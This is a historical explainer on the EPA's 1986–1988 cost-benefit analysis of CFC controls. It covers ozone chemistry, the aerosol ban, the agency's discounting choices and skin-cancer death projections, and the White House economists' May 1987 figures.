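# The EPA's cost-benefit analysis of CFC controls, 1986 to 1988

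## CFCs, the ozone layer and the first American controls, to 1985

Between 1986 and 1988 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how many Americans would fall ill and die if the world kept increasing its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It then compared the value of preventing that harm with the cost of controls. The EPA found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, since controls costing tens of billions of dollars would prevent most of the millions of skin cancer deaths it projected. White House economists reached a similar answer in May 1987, during the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty of September 1987 that committed its members to cut CFC use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that a purely domestic weighing of costs and benefits drove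 American support for the treaty, and that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if it had made them alone.

Chemists identified the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1974, and the federal government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The EPA proposed a second round of controls in 1980, but it stalled for five years.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are nontoxic, do not burn, react with almost nothing and absorb heat well, so manufacturers found many uses for them. In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, written in the spring of 1981, the Stanford law professor Robert Rabin described the main ones. CFCs were used to blow the foam in mattresses, car seats, building insulation and egg cartons, to cool refrigerators and car interiors, and to clean circuit boards. They had also been a common propellant in spray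 cans. According to the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), American companies made 376 million kilograms of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in the peak year of 1974, and 56 percent of that went into aerosols. The United States then accounted for almost half of world CFC use.

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. It forms when sunlight splits ordinary two-atom oxygen molecules and a freed atom joins an intact molecule. Other reactions break ozone down at about the same rate. The EPA noted that all the ozone overhead would make a layer only about 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure.

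Most chlorine compounds break up in the lower atmosphere. CFCs are too stable for that, and they drift upward intact until the strong ultraviolet light of the stratosphere splits them and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second uses up a loose oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone and releases the chlorine atom to start again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and one atom can destroy ozone over and over. Bromine works the same way. Its main industrial source in the stratosphere is the halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

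Because CFCs are so stable, they also stay in the atmosphere for many decades, in some cases for more than a century, so emissions accumulate from year to year. The EPA's scientific review estimated that global emissions would have to fall by about 85 percent just to hold the concentration of CFC-11 or CFC-12 steady, because natural processes were removing only about 15 percent as much each year as the world was releasing. If removal stays proportional to the amount in the air, constant emissions would raise the concentration to nearly seven times its level at the time (1/0.15) before removal matched emissions. A freeze on emissions would therefore slow the build-up, but the concentration would keep rising for a long time. If a government waits for measurable damage before acting, the damage will keep growing for decades afterwards.

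Ozone matters to health because it filters ultraviolet light. It blocks all of the shortest wavelengths (UV-C, below 290 nanometres) and none of the longest (UV-A, 320 to 400 nanometres). It blocks only part of UV-B, the band in between, so a thinner ozone layer lets more UV-B through. Within that band, the shorter wavelengths do far more biological harm. In an experiment that the EPA cited, light at 300 nanometres damaged DNA about 300 times as effectively as light at 320. Ozone also absorbs the shorter wavelengths best, so a 1 percent loss of ozone raises the biologically damaging dose by more than 1 percent.

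Skin cancer is the best-studied effect of ozone loss. In the 1980s Americans developed between 400,000 and 500,000 cases a year of basal cell and squamous cell cancer, together called nonmelanoma skin cancer. These cancers are disfiguring but seldom fatal. Melanoma was much rarer, at about 25,000 cases a year, and killed about 5,000 people annually. The National Academy of Sciences, on which the government relied for its ozone science, estimated in 1979 that each 1 percent of ozone lost would raise nonmelanoma cases by about 4 percent and melanoma cases by about 2 percent. The melanoma estimate was less certain because laboratory workers had not managed to turn pigment cells cancerous with UV-B, so the link rested on patterns of disease in human populations. Rabin used the usual shorthand and described nonmelanoma cancer as nonfatal. The EPA later put its death rate at about 1 percent of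 cases, which implies 4,000 to 5,000 deaths a year, close to the number from melanoma.

### The aerosol ban

Scientists had worried since the early 1970s that supersonic aircraft, fertilizers and the planned space shuttle might damage stratospheric ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could damage it too, because they would reach the stratosphere unaltered and release chlorine there. Congress held hearings that December.

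Consumers and companies began to abandon CFC sprays before any federal ban took effect. News reports put shoppers off the sprays, and makers of pump bottles and of cans with hydrocarbon propellants advertised that their products contained no CFCs. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol manufacturer, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays the same month. Releases from aerosols fell by about two-fifths, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the official statistics in the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978).

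Federal agencies were slower to act. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned down a request for action from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, for lack of evidence. The National Academy's report of September 1976 supported Molina and Rowland but advised the government to postpone regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EPA proposed a phase-out the following month anyway. When the three agencies set out a timetable in 1977, the CPSC expected the phase-out to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers that Americans bought each year. Most of the rest already used other propellants.

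The final rules appeared on March 17, 1978. The FDA regulated food, drugs and cosmetics under its own statute, and the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act for other products. Companies had to stop making CFC sprays by December 15, 1978, and stop shipping them between states by April 15, 1979, according to the trade journal article *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*. The agencies exempted uses they considered essential, including asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some aircraft maintenance and military needs.

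*Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, contains a copy of the FDA's published reasons. They include an exchange that recurred in every later round of the debate. The American Chemical Society objected that this was the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection", called that a dangerous precedent, and added that a delay of a year or two would have very little effect on ozone. The FDA commissioner agreed that scientists had not fully verified the models, but replied that parts of them had passed tests and that the law did not require the agency to wait for actual injuries. He also judged the inconvenience of switching to other sprays small compared with the risk.

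The Society was right that a one-year delay would change little, because CFCs accumulate slowly in the atmosphere. But the same argument can be made every year, and the emissions from all those years add up.

By the mid-1980s aerosols accounted for only about 5 percent of American production of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Canada, Norway, Sweden and Belgium also banned CFC sprays, and the European Economic Community cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level. World CFC use stayed roughly flat from 1974 into the early 1980s.

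Meanwhile, Congress had given the EPA a much broader power in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. It told the agency to sponsor research, report back, and propose controls on any substance or activity whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The standard of evidence was low, since the EPA did not have to show that harm had occurred. The agency had to consider the feasibility and cost of controls, but this provision did not require benefits to exceed costs.

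### The stalled proposal of 1980

The aerosol ban did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents, and these uses were growing. In late 1979 the National Academy published a more worrying forecast. It estimated that if CFC emissions continued at the 1977 rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose 16.5 percent of its ozone, half of it within 35 years. The margin of error was plus or minus 11.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. If emissions grew by 7 percent a year, the Academy estimated a 75 percent chance that the eventual loss would exceed 30 percent. If each 1 percent loss of ozone raises the number of nonmelanoma skin cancer cases by 4 percent, a 16.5 percent loss would mean about two-thirds more cases, or several hundred thousand more a year in the United States.

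On October 7, 1980, the EPA responded with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comment before an agency drafts a rule. Rabin, who had worked at the EPA the year before, described the options it considered. The agency rejected waiting, because American industry and foreign governments would take inaction as a sign that it was not seriously concerned. It also rejected large immediate cuts, preferring to freeze American production at current levels and to cut it when other producing countries took matching steps.

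One reason for that preference was that the United States by then produced only about a third of world emissions, and a CFC molecule does the same damage wherever it is released. Assuming that emissions grew until 1990 and then held steady, with no controls abroad, the EPA calculated an eventual ozone loss of 32 percent without American action and 26 percent with an immediate American cut of 70 percent. That difference of six percentage points would matter a great deal for skin cancer, but four-fifths of the ozone loss would remain. The agency also feared that a deep American cut might persuade foreign producers that the problem had shrunk enough to ignore.

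The EPA leaned toward enforcing the freeze with marketable permits. It would issue permits for a fixed total quantity of CFCs and let companies trade them. It would measure that quantity by chlorine content, so that the more destructive types used up more permits. A firm that could switch cheaply to something else would sell its permits to one that could not. Economists had written about such systems for years, but no regulator had yet run one.

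The EPA had turned to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, to study the costs. RAND's study of June 1980, *Economic Implications of Regulating Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions from Nonaerosol Applications*, projected that American production would grow about 7 percent a year and that emissions would more than double by 1990. It compared two ways of limiting emissions. Mandatory technical standards, such as requiring equipment to recover CFCs in foam factories, would slow the growth but not stop it, and RAND found no workable standard for car air conditioners or building insulation. Permits could achieve the same reduction at about half the compliance cost.

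However, permits would raise the price of CFCs by making them scarce, and RAND estimated that buyers would pay more than $1.5 billion for permits over ten years. This money would be a transfer, not a loss to the economy as a whole, because someone else would receive it, but it would still be a cost to the companies that paid it. A later RAND report, *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), compared auctioning the permits with giving them away and found no option that was at once cheap to administer, efficient and fair to everyone.

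Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, also estimated that freezing American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million over the decade to 1990. The cost would be at the lower end if industry adopted CFC-saving methods early, and at the higher end if it adjusted slowly. Spread over ten years and some 230 million people, the higher figure comes to about 15 cents per person per year. Transfers could be up to twelve times as large as these costs. Some makers of foam packaging might close, laying off as many as 2,000 workers nationwide.

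In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) reviewed about 100 methods and identified nine that looked practical without serious economic effects nationwide.

The changing scientific forecast, as well as cost, helps explain why the proposal stalled. In January 1981, at a European Commission workshop in Brussels, scientists presented new measurements of reaction rates in the stratosphere that lowered the expected ozone loss at 1977 emission levels from 16.5 percent to about 10. The new figure was well within the Academy's range of 5 to 28 percent, and a 10 percent loss would still mean roughly 40 percent more nonmelanoma skin cancer. But the forecast had fallen by two-fifths in little more than a year, which made it a weak basis for a contested rule, and the chemical industry was already arguing that the government should do nothing until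 instruments detected an actual loss.

Between 1975 and 1985, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeatedly used its atmospheric model to predict how much ozone would be lost if emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed at their 1974 level. The predicted loss averaged 12.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. In 1988 the EPA called these results relatively consistent, and none of them showed a gain in ozone. But someone deciding on controls in 1981 or 1982 did not have the ten-year average, only the latest prediction, which they knew had just changed.

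Growth in CFC use, the other cause of alarm, also seemed to have paused. World totals looked flat because the fall in aerosol use offset growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents. Under these conditions, the EPA neither issued a rule nor withdrew its notice.

### Executive Order 12291 and the economics of delayed harm

Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month after the EPA published its notice, and he signed Executive Order 12291 in February 1981. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) summarizes the order as directing agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs. Agencies had to prepare a regulatory impact analysis (RIA) of the costs and benefits of each major rule, chiefly those with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year.

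Earlier presidents had also reviewed regulations, but less strictly. The Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation* explained in 1981 that under the previous system, White House aides had to show that a proposed rule was not cost-effective. The order instead required an agency to show that a rule's benefits exceeded its costs before proposing it, unless a statute expressly forbade the test. The same article complained that the order gave no guidance on benefits that nobody could quantify. This gap mattered for ozone because the Academy had warned of harm to crops and to the larvae of crab and shrimp, almost none of which had been reliably quantified, let alone valued in dollars.

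Even skin cancer, for which there were numerical estimates, was hard to fit into such a test. The costs of controlling CFCs are in dollars and fall on companies and their customers within a few years. The benefits are avoided illnesses and deaths, many of them among people not yet born. To compare the two, an economist has to put a dollar value on deaths and then convert future dollars to their present value.

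The value of a statistical life is the dollar value that people place on small reductions in their risk of dying, added up over enough people to prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $2 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much money they would accept to die.

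The discount rate does the second. It is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future costs and benefits to express them in today's money. One reason for discounting is that money invested now grows, so that a smaller sum today can pay for a larger benefit later. Another is that future generations will probably be richer, and an extra dollar will mean less to them. The total of a stream of costs or benefits after discounting is its present value. For benefits B₁, B₂ and so on up to B_T, arriving in years 1 to T, and a discount rate r, the formula is:

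PV = B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + … + B_T/(1 + r)^T

A rule on CFCs might prevent a death 50 years from now. If that life is again valued at $2 million, the present value at a discount rate of 3 percent is $2 million divided by 1.03⁵⁰, or about $456,000. At 7 percent it is about $68,000, so an analyst using the higher rate would spend less than a sixth as much to prevent the same death.

The discount rate matters much more for ozone rules, whose benefits come long after their costs, than for a rule on factory accidents, where the two arrive close together. Discounting is also what critics of cost-benefit analysis object to most strongly. Many people find it reasonable to discount money but troubling to discount deaths, and a high enough rate makes almost any harm to people a century away look negligible. When the EPA later analyzed CFC rules, it had to choose a discount rate and a value of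 life, and it also tested alternatives to both.

In 1984 the NRDC sued the EPA, arguing that the agency's 1980 notice amounted to an official finding that CFCs threatened the stratosphere, and that the Clean Air Act therefore required it either to regulate promptly or to withdraw the notice formally. The two sides settled in 1985, joined by the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group. The settlement set deadlines of May 1, 1987, for a proposed decision and November 1, 1987, for a final one, which the court later extended. It did not commit the EPA to any controls, and as Congressman John Dingell pointed out to the agency in 1987, a reasoned decision to take no action would also have satisfied it.

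In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which provided for joint research and the exchange of data but set no limits on CFCs. Reagan sent it to the Senate that September with a request for early approval. The same year the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling rapidly each spring, a loss that no atmospheric model had predicted. World CFC emissions had also begun to rise again, because growth in air conditioning, refrigeration and foam had outweighed the reductions from the aerosol bans. How long that growth would last became the most important assumption in the EPA's 1986 projections.

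## How the EPA estimated skin-cancer deaths, 1986–1987

The EPA took up CFCs again in January 1986, when it published a Stratospheric Ozone Protection Plan to replace the stalled 1980 notice. The agency promised a new round of research before it decided on controls. It held workshops that spring on future demand for CFCs and ways to reduce it, and a conference in June on the effects of ozone loss. By the end of the year, its staff had drafted a five-volume risk assessment of the physical harm that would follow if CFC use kept growing.

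In its central calculation, the EPA projected in turn how much of each chemical the world would use, when it would escape into the air, how much ozone it would destroy, how much more UV-B would reach the ground, and how many more Americans would develop skin cancer and die of it. The calculation left out effects that nobody could quantify. The agency thought the worldwide risks to plants, aquatic life and the human immune system might be greater than the risk of skin cancer, but it knew much less about them.

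The EPA's estimates changed from version to version. Science News covered the draft risk assessment in *EPA Estimates Major Long-Term Ozone Risks* on November 15, 1986. The final version, Hoffman's *Assessing the risks of trace gases that can modify the stratosphere*, came out in late 1987 (the EPA's own documents give both October and December). The best-known totals, including 3.7 million deaths, come from the final regulatory impact analysis (RIA) of August 1988, more than ten months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The EPA based the RIA on the risk assessment but used newer figures for the growth of CFC use.

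### Projecting the use of CFCs

Several researchers had projected CFC use for the EPA in 1986, including Frank Camm and James Hammitt at RAND, the economists William Nordhaus of Yale and Gary Yohe of Wesleyan, and Michael Gibbs of ICF, the consulting firm that did much of the agency's modelling. All of them tied future use to economic growth, because the two had moved together in the past. Gibbs and a team at RAND found that CFC use had generally grown faster than income per person. They thought refrigerator sales in rich countries would probably grow only as fast as the population, while newer uses, such as solvents for cleaning electronics, would outpace the economy.

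The EPA ran six "what-if" scenarios in its risk assessment rather than choosing one forecast. They ranged from an 80 percent worldwide cut by 2010 to growth of 5 percent a year until 2050. The agency used a rate from the middle of that range, 2.5 percent growth a year, in its draft RIA of December 1987. That rate already looked low for the short term, because American production of CFC-11 had risen by 14.5 percent in 1986 and 11 percent in 1987, and production of CFC-12 by 6.8 and 14.3 percent. For the final RIA, the EPA raised its assumed American growth rate to 3.75 percent a year until 1992 and kept 2.5 percent after that.

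The EPA assumed different growth rates in CFC use for other regions. For the Soviet bloc it used 8 percent a year until 1990, because the Soviet Union had announced during the treaty negotiations that it planned to expand at that rate. For China and India it assumed 15 percent a year until 1992 and then 10 percent, four times the American rate, until 2000. For the slowest-growing developing countries it assumed only 1 to 1.5 percent. It assumed that every region's use would grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2050 and then stop growing. The agency chose 2050 for convenience in modelling, not because it expected demand to level off then.

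Growth of 2.5 percent a year multiplies use by 3.4 over fifty years. Together with the faster growth before 2000, this raised projected world use from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050. These kilograms are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys relative to CFC-11, so a kilogram of halon 1301 counts as ten.

The EPA next estimated when the chemicals would reach the air. CFCs in spray cans and flexible foam escape almost at once. Rigid insulating foam releases about 14 percent in the first year and 32 percent within six years, and the EPA assumed that the rest would escape by the twentieth. Car air conditioners would lose all their CFC within about four years and household refrigerators within about seventeen. Solvent users would release 85 percent in the first year and bury or destroy the rest. Emissions therefore lagged behind use, and equipment already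 in service would keep leaking after any ban on new production.

### From emissions to ozone loss

The EPA used a simplified version of the Lawrence Livermore model to estimate ozone loss from emissions. The full model was one-dimensional, representing the atmosphere as a single column of air with no latitudes or seasons. It calculated the chemistry and vertical movement of gases at each height. In 1986 P. S. Connell of Lawrence Livermore fitted equations to the full model's results, so that an analyst could calculate the change in total ozone from a path of emissions without running the full model.

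The equations also needed figures for three other gases. Carbon dioxide and methane offset some of the damage from CFCs, and nitrous oxide can raise or lower ozone depending on how much chlorine is present. The EPA assumed that all three would keep rising, with carbon dioxide going from 350 parts per million in 1985 to 625 in 2075. This assumption reduced the projected ozone loss. When the agency tested a future in which governments held global warming to 2°C, the projected ozone loss under the treaty's cuts was much larger.

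In the no-controls case, a projection without any CFC or halon regulation, the world would lose 1.0 percent of its 1985 ozone by 2000, 4.6 percent by 2025, 15.7 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2075. The loss would more than triple between 2050 and 2075, even though use would no longer be growing, because the chemicals would still be accumulating in the air. With cuts like those in the Montreal Protocol, the loss in 2075 would be 1.9 percent.

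The EPA capped ozone loss at 50 percent because the model runs behind its equations did not go beyond that level, though the equations themselves gave larger losses. The agency pointed out that the cap makes its no-controls estimate too low in the long run, which is true if the equations are right. But the projection stays at 50 percent, the limit of what the modellers had examined, from about 2075 onward, when most of the cancers would occur.

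In April 1987 other modellers checked the simplified version at a meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, where they ran several models on the same control strategies. All the models, including the simplified one, gave similar ozone losses "within acceptable limits", according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary, *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987). The EPA added that its version gave slightly low estimates in some cases. Two-dimensional models, which include latitude, suggested that the average loss could be higher than one-dimensional models indicated and that losses would be worst beyond 40 degrees from the equator, a zone that includes the northern United States.

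Agreement between models shows that Connell's equations reproduced the chemistry as it was understood at the time, but not that this understanding was complete. The EPA acknowledged that the models failed to match some measurements of other gases in the stratosphere.

### From ultraviolet light to deaths

The EPA next converted ozone loss into ultraviolet exposure. If the world froze its CFC use, for example, the agency expected an ozone loss of about 7 percent by 2075 and a 15.1 percent increase in exposure. It then estimated the additional cancers with one formula:

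fractional change in cases = (1 + fractional change in exposure)^b − 1

The exponent b is roughly the percentage by which cases rise when exposure rises by 1 percent. The EPA called it the biological amplification factor and took different values for each type of cancer and each sex. The middle estimates were:

| Cancer | b for men | b for women |
|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell, cases | 2.03 | 2.22 |
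| Basal cell, cases | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Melanoma of the face, head and neck, cases | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Melanoma of the trunk and legs, cases | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Melanoma, deaths | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The table's values of b for squamous and basal cell cancer and for melanoma deaths were calculated by weighting each wavelength of ultraviolet light by its power to damage DNA. Weighting by power to cause sunburn instead makes b about a tenth higher. The statistical errors were larger than this difference. One standard error either way gave a range of 1.42 to 2.64 for squamous cell cancer in men and 0.32 to 1.16 for basal cell cancer in women.

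If men's exposure rose by 15.1 percent, the formula predicts that their squamous cell cancer cases would rise by about a third (1.151^2.03 − 1 ≈ 0.33). In a group of men who would otherwise have had 100,000 of these cancers, about 33,000 more would occur. The EPA assumed that 3.75 percent of squamous cell cancers are fatal, which implies about 1,240 more deaths. The same increase in exposure would raise men's melanoma deaths by only 6 percent. Across both sexes and the two types of nonmelanoma cancer, the predicted increases in cases range from 11 to 37 percent. The National Academy's 1979 rule of 4 percent more cases for each 1 percent of ozone lost would give about 28 percent, so the old and new methods produced fairly similar results.

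The exponents matter much more at higher exposures. If exposure doubles, squamous cell cancers in men quadruple, while their melanoma deaths rise by only about a third. In the no-controls case, exposure would more than double by 2075.

The EPA applied the formula to a model of the American population divided by region, sex, race and nine age groups. It assumed that skin cancer would rise only among white people. To estimate deaths from nonmelanoma skin cancer, it multiplied the additional cases by fixed fatality rates of 3.75 percent for squamous cell cancer and 0.31 percent for basal cell cancer. It estimated melanoma deaths directly, using exponents from a study by Hugh Pitcher of the EPA that related American death rates for 1950–1979 to satellite estimates of ultraviolet exposure.

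### The totals

The EPA estimated that, without controls, Americans born before 2075 would develop about 178 million additional nonmelanoma skin cancers and 890,000 additional melanomas over their lifetimes, and that about 3.7 million more of them would die of skin cancer. It also estimated that ozone loss would cause about 20 million additional cases of cataract.

| Year of birth | Additional nonmelanoma cases | Additional melanoma cases | Additional deaths |
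|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 3.5 million | 21,800 | 66,000 |
| 1986–2029 | 42.5 million | 222,200 | 856,000 |
| 2030–2074 | 132.0 million | 649,300 | 2,818,000 |
| All | 178.0 million | 893,300 | 3,740,000 |

The EPA estimated that three-quarters of the deaths would occur among people born in 2030 or later, and fewer than 2 percent among people alive at the time.

Even with the ozone layer intact, the EPA expected the same population to develop about 160 million nonmelanoma cancers and 4.2 million melanomas, and about 3 million of them to die of skin cancer. Without controls, the number of cases would roughly double and the number of deaths would more than double.

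Squamous cell cancer accounts for 3.2 million of the 3.7 million additional deaths, basal cell cancer for about 284,000 and melanoma for about 211,000. Melanoma's small share is surprising, since doctors regard it as the deadly form of skin cancer, and with the ozone layer intact the EPA expected nearly as many deaths from melanoma (1.2 million) as from squamous cell cancer (about 1.4 million). But squamous cell cancer responds to ultraviolet light with an exponent of about 2, and melanoma deaths with one well below 1, so a large increase in exposure raises squamous cell deaths far more than melanoma deaths.

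The EPA estimated that there would be about 91,000 additional skin-cancer deaths with cuts similar to the treaty's. It assumed that countries accounting for 94 percent of CFC use in the rest of the developed world, and 65 percent in the developing world, would take part.

### Why the 1986 draft gave lower numbers

The draft that reached the press in November 1986 gave much smaller totals. In a newsletter item, Peter Montague reported that the EPA predicted 40 million cases of skin cancer and 800,000 deaths over the next 88 years if current trends continued. Controls would reduce the toll by 90 percent, and faster growth in CFC use would increase it fourfold.

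By the following spring the estimates had risen. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers, contains draft testimony that Eileen Claussen, who directed the EPA's Office of Program Development, was to give to the Senate on May 13, 1987. The draft estimated that without controls, and with CFC use growing by 2.5 percent a year, there would be 105 million additional skin-cancer cases and 2 million deaths. A worldwide freeze would avert 92 million cases and 1.8 million deaths, and a 50 percent cut would avert 97 million cases and 1.9 million deaths. The draft said the agency's cost and benefit figures were preliminary and might change.

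In all three versions, deaths come to about 2 percent of cases. The estimated number of cancers changed, but the EPA had evidently not decided that skin cancer was deadlier than it had thought. There are two likely reasons for the change.

One difference is the period covered. The draft counted cancers over the next 88 years, to about 2074. Claussen's figures and those in the RIA cover the whole lives of everyone born by about that date, including cancers that people born in the 2060s would develop in the twenty-second century. Most skin cancers come late in life, and someone born in 2030 would be only 44 in 2074, so the draft's count would leave out most cancers among people born after 2030. In the EPA's final figures, people born before 2030 account for 46 million of the additional cases and about 920,000 of the deaths. These numbers are close to the draft's totals but don't match exactly,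 because some of those people would fall ill after 2074 and some younger people would fall ill before it.

Between May 1987 and August 1988, the EPA also raised its growth rates for CFC use in the years up to 1992. A few years of faster growth raise use in every later year, because each year's percentage increase applies to a larger base. The higher rates probably explain much of the rise in the estimate from 105 million cases to nearly 179 million.

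Montague may have been loosely describing the same group of people that the EPA counted later. If so, growth and the ozone projections would have to explain the whole difference. They could, since four times the draft's 40 million is 160 million, which is not far from the final total.

### Weak points in the estimate

The EPA gave a statistical uncertainty of plus or minus 50 percent for its cancer estimates in any one scenario. The differences between scenarios were far greater. Depending on how fast CFCs and other gases increased, the projected change in ozone by 2075 ranged from a loss of more than 50 percent to a gain of about 3 percent. The projected change in skin cancer ranged from more than 200 million additional cases to 6.5 million fewer. The agency named the growth of CFC and halon use as the largest source of uncertainty.

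The EPA conceded that forecasts of CFC demand 64 years ahead were "necessarily speculative". CFC use had recently been flat for years, and a cheap substitute could have ended the new growth at any time. The EPA countered that the decline of CFC sprays could not happen twice, and that inventors had kept finding new uses for CFCs as well as replacements.

The projected level of use was plausible. According to the EPA, the average American used about 1.2 kilograms of CFCs in 1985, and the average person in Japan or the European Economic Community used about 0.9. If nine or ten billion people shared the 7 billion weighted kilograms projected for 2050, each would use 0.7 or 0.8. Average use worldwide would therefore have to rise, over two generations of economic growth, most of the way to the level that rich countries had already reached.

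The no-controls case also assumes that governments and consumers would go on using CFCs as before while the world lost a sixth of its ozone by 2050 and skin cancer rose steeply, which is harder to believe. Americans had abandoned CFC sprays in the 1970s because of a theory, and they would surely have done more in response to visible harm. The assumption is reasonable for a baseline, since the EPA needed a future without regulation for comparison. But if the real alternative to a treaty in 1987 was a treaty in 2010 or 2020, acting early saved fewer than 3.6 million lives. It would still have saved many, because CFCs released before a late treaty would have gone on destroying ozone for much of the following century.

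Critics could also attack the link between UV-B and melanoma, which laboratory experiments had not confirmed. The EPA answered that recent studies of human populations, including large comparisons of patients with healthy people, pointed to an important role for sunlight. Janice Longstreth edited a separate volume of the risk assessment on the question. The dispute has little effect on the estimated death toll, which falls by only 6 percent if melanoma is excluded.

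The fatality rate of squamous cell cancer matters far more. The EPA said that its figure of about 1 percent for nonmelanoma cancers as a group was based on limited information, and it applied the rates of the 1980s to cancers that would occur as late as the 2100s. If doctors halved the proportion of squamous cell cancers that are fatal, the additional deaths would fall from 3.7 million to about 2.1 million. A century of medical progress might easily achieve this, since surgeons can usually cure these cancers if they are treated early. In response to public comments, the EPA added tests that assumed better medical treatment to the final RIA.

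The estimate also assumed that people would spend as much time in the sun as before. Rubenstein defended this assumption in *Declaration of Reva Rubenstein, Ph.D*, part of a 2006 lawsuit over the ozone-depleting pesticide methyl bromide. Rubenstein had been science adviser to the head of the EPA's ozone division and by then worked for ICF, whose mid-1980s health model underlay the RIA. According to Rubenstein, any forecast of how people would change their habits would be speculative, and modelling such changes was beyond the science of the time.

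That defence is fair for the small ozone losses at issue in 2006. It is weaker for a loss of 50 percent, when fair-skinned people would burn much faster and many would cover up or stay indoors, so the EPA probably overstated the number of cancers. But people who avoid the sun to escape cancer are also worse off, and the agency did not count that loss.

Leaving out the Antarctic ozone hole tended to lower the EPA's estimate of skin-cancer deaths. Spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by as much as half since the late 1970s. The EPA omitted the hole because scientists in 1987 did not yet know whether chlorine, air movements or changes in the sun had caused it. They also could not assume that the same thing would happen over populated regions, because the stratosphere over Antarctica is unlike that elsewhere. The agency also set aside preliminary satellite readings that suggested a worldwide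 ozone loss of 4 to 6 percent within several years.

Each of those decisions was defensible, and the caution about the satellite data proved right when a later review found that the instrument had drifted. But together they left the EPA with a model that had failed to predict the largest ozone loss yet measured. The agency named one possible cause of that loss, chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, which its model did not include. An early study suggested that these reactions could make ozone much more sensitive to chlorine. So the EPA may well have underestimated how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, but it overestimated how long people would go on releasing them and exposing themselves to the sun.

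### The Science Advisory Board's review

The EPA submitted the draft risk assessment to its Science Advisory Board, a body of outside scientists, in December 1986. The board set up a special panel under Margaret Kripke. She had already testified to the Senate about the panel's conclusions when Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, prepared to testify there in May 1987. Thomas's draft testimony, also in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, summarizes the panel's view.

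According to Thomas, the panel thought the EPA had done a "commendable job" of bringing the research together. It agreed that continued use of CFCs created a large risk of ozone loss, and noted that more sophisticated models predicted greater losses at high latitudes. It also agreed that the resulting UV-B could cause more skin cancer and cataracts, alter the immune system and harm plants and aquatic life. But it stressed that scientists had done little research on many of these effects and could quantify only skin cancer.

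Thomas, as administrator, was describing a review of his own agency's work, but his account includes the panel's reservations. It supports the direction of the EPA's argument more than any particular number, and he mentioned no death toll in connection with the panel. In his draft, he also went further than the risk assessment on Antarctica, saying that early evidence from an American expedition suggested that chlorine played some part in the ozone hole.

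The EPA revised the assessment and returned it to members of the panel before publication. On January 29, 1988, Norton Nelson, who chaired the board's executive committee, wrote to Thomas to close the review. In the letter, as quoted by the EPA, he said the final document had "adequately responded" to the panel's advice on all major scientific issues. By then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, and the EPA had proposed the rule to carry it out.

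## The White House economists' calculation of May 1987

The EPA's death estimates reached the White House in the spring of 1987, while American diplomats were negotiating what became the Montreal Protocol. Several agencies had asked for a review of the American position, and the Domestic Policy Council (DPC), the cabinet-level body that handled such disputes, was to meet on May 20. On May 15, Thomas Moore of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the president's economists, proposed adding a paragraph on costs and benefits to the background paper for the meeting.

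The negotiators' draft treaty would freeze CFC use at its 1986 level, cut it by 20 percent a few years later, and then possibly cut it by another 30 percent. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) gave one set of figures for the freeze and the 20 percent cut combined, and another for the further 30 percent cut. The last column below divides his estimate of benefits by his estimate of deaths.

| Action | American deaths avoided | Benefit (1987 dollars) | Benefit per death |
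|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze plus automatic 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | $1.338 million |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | $1.347 million |

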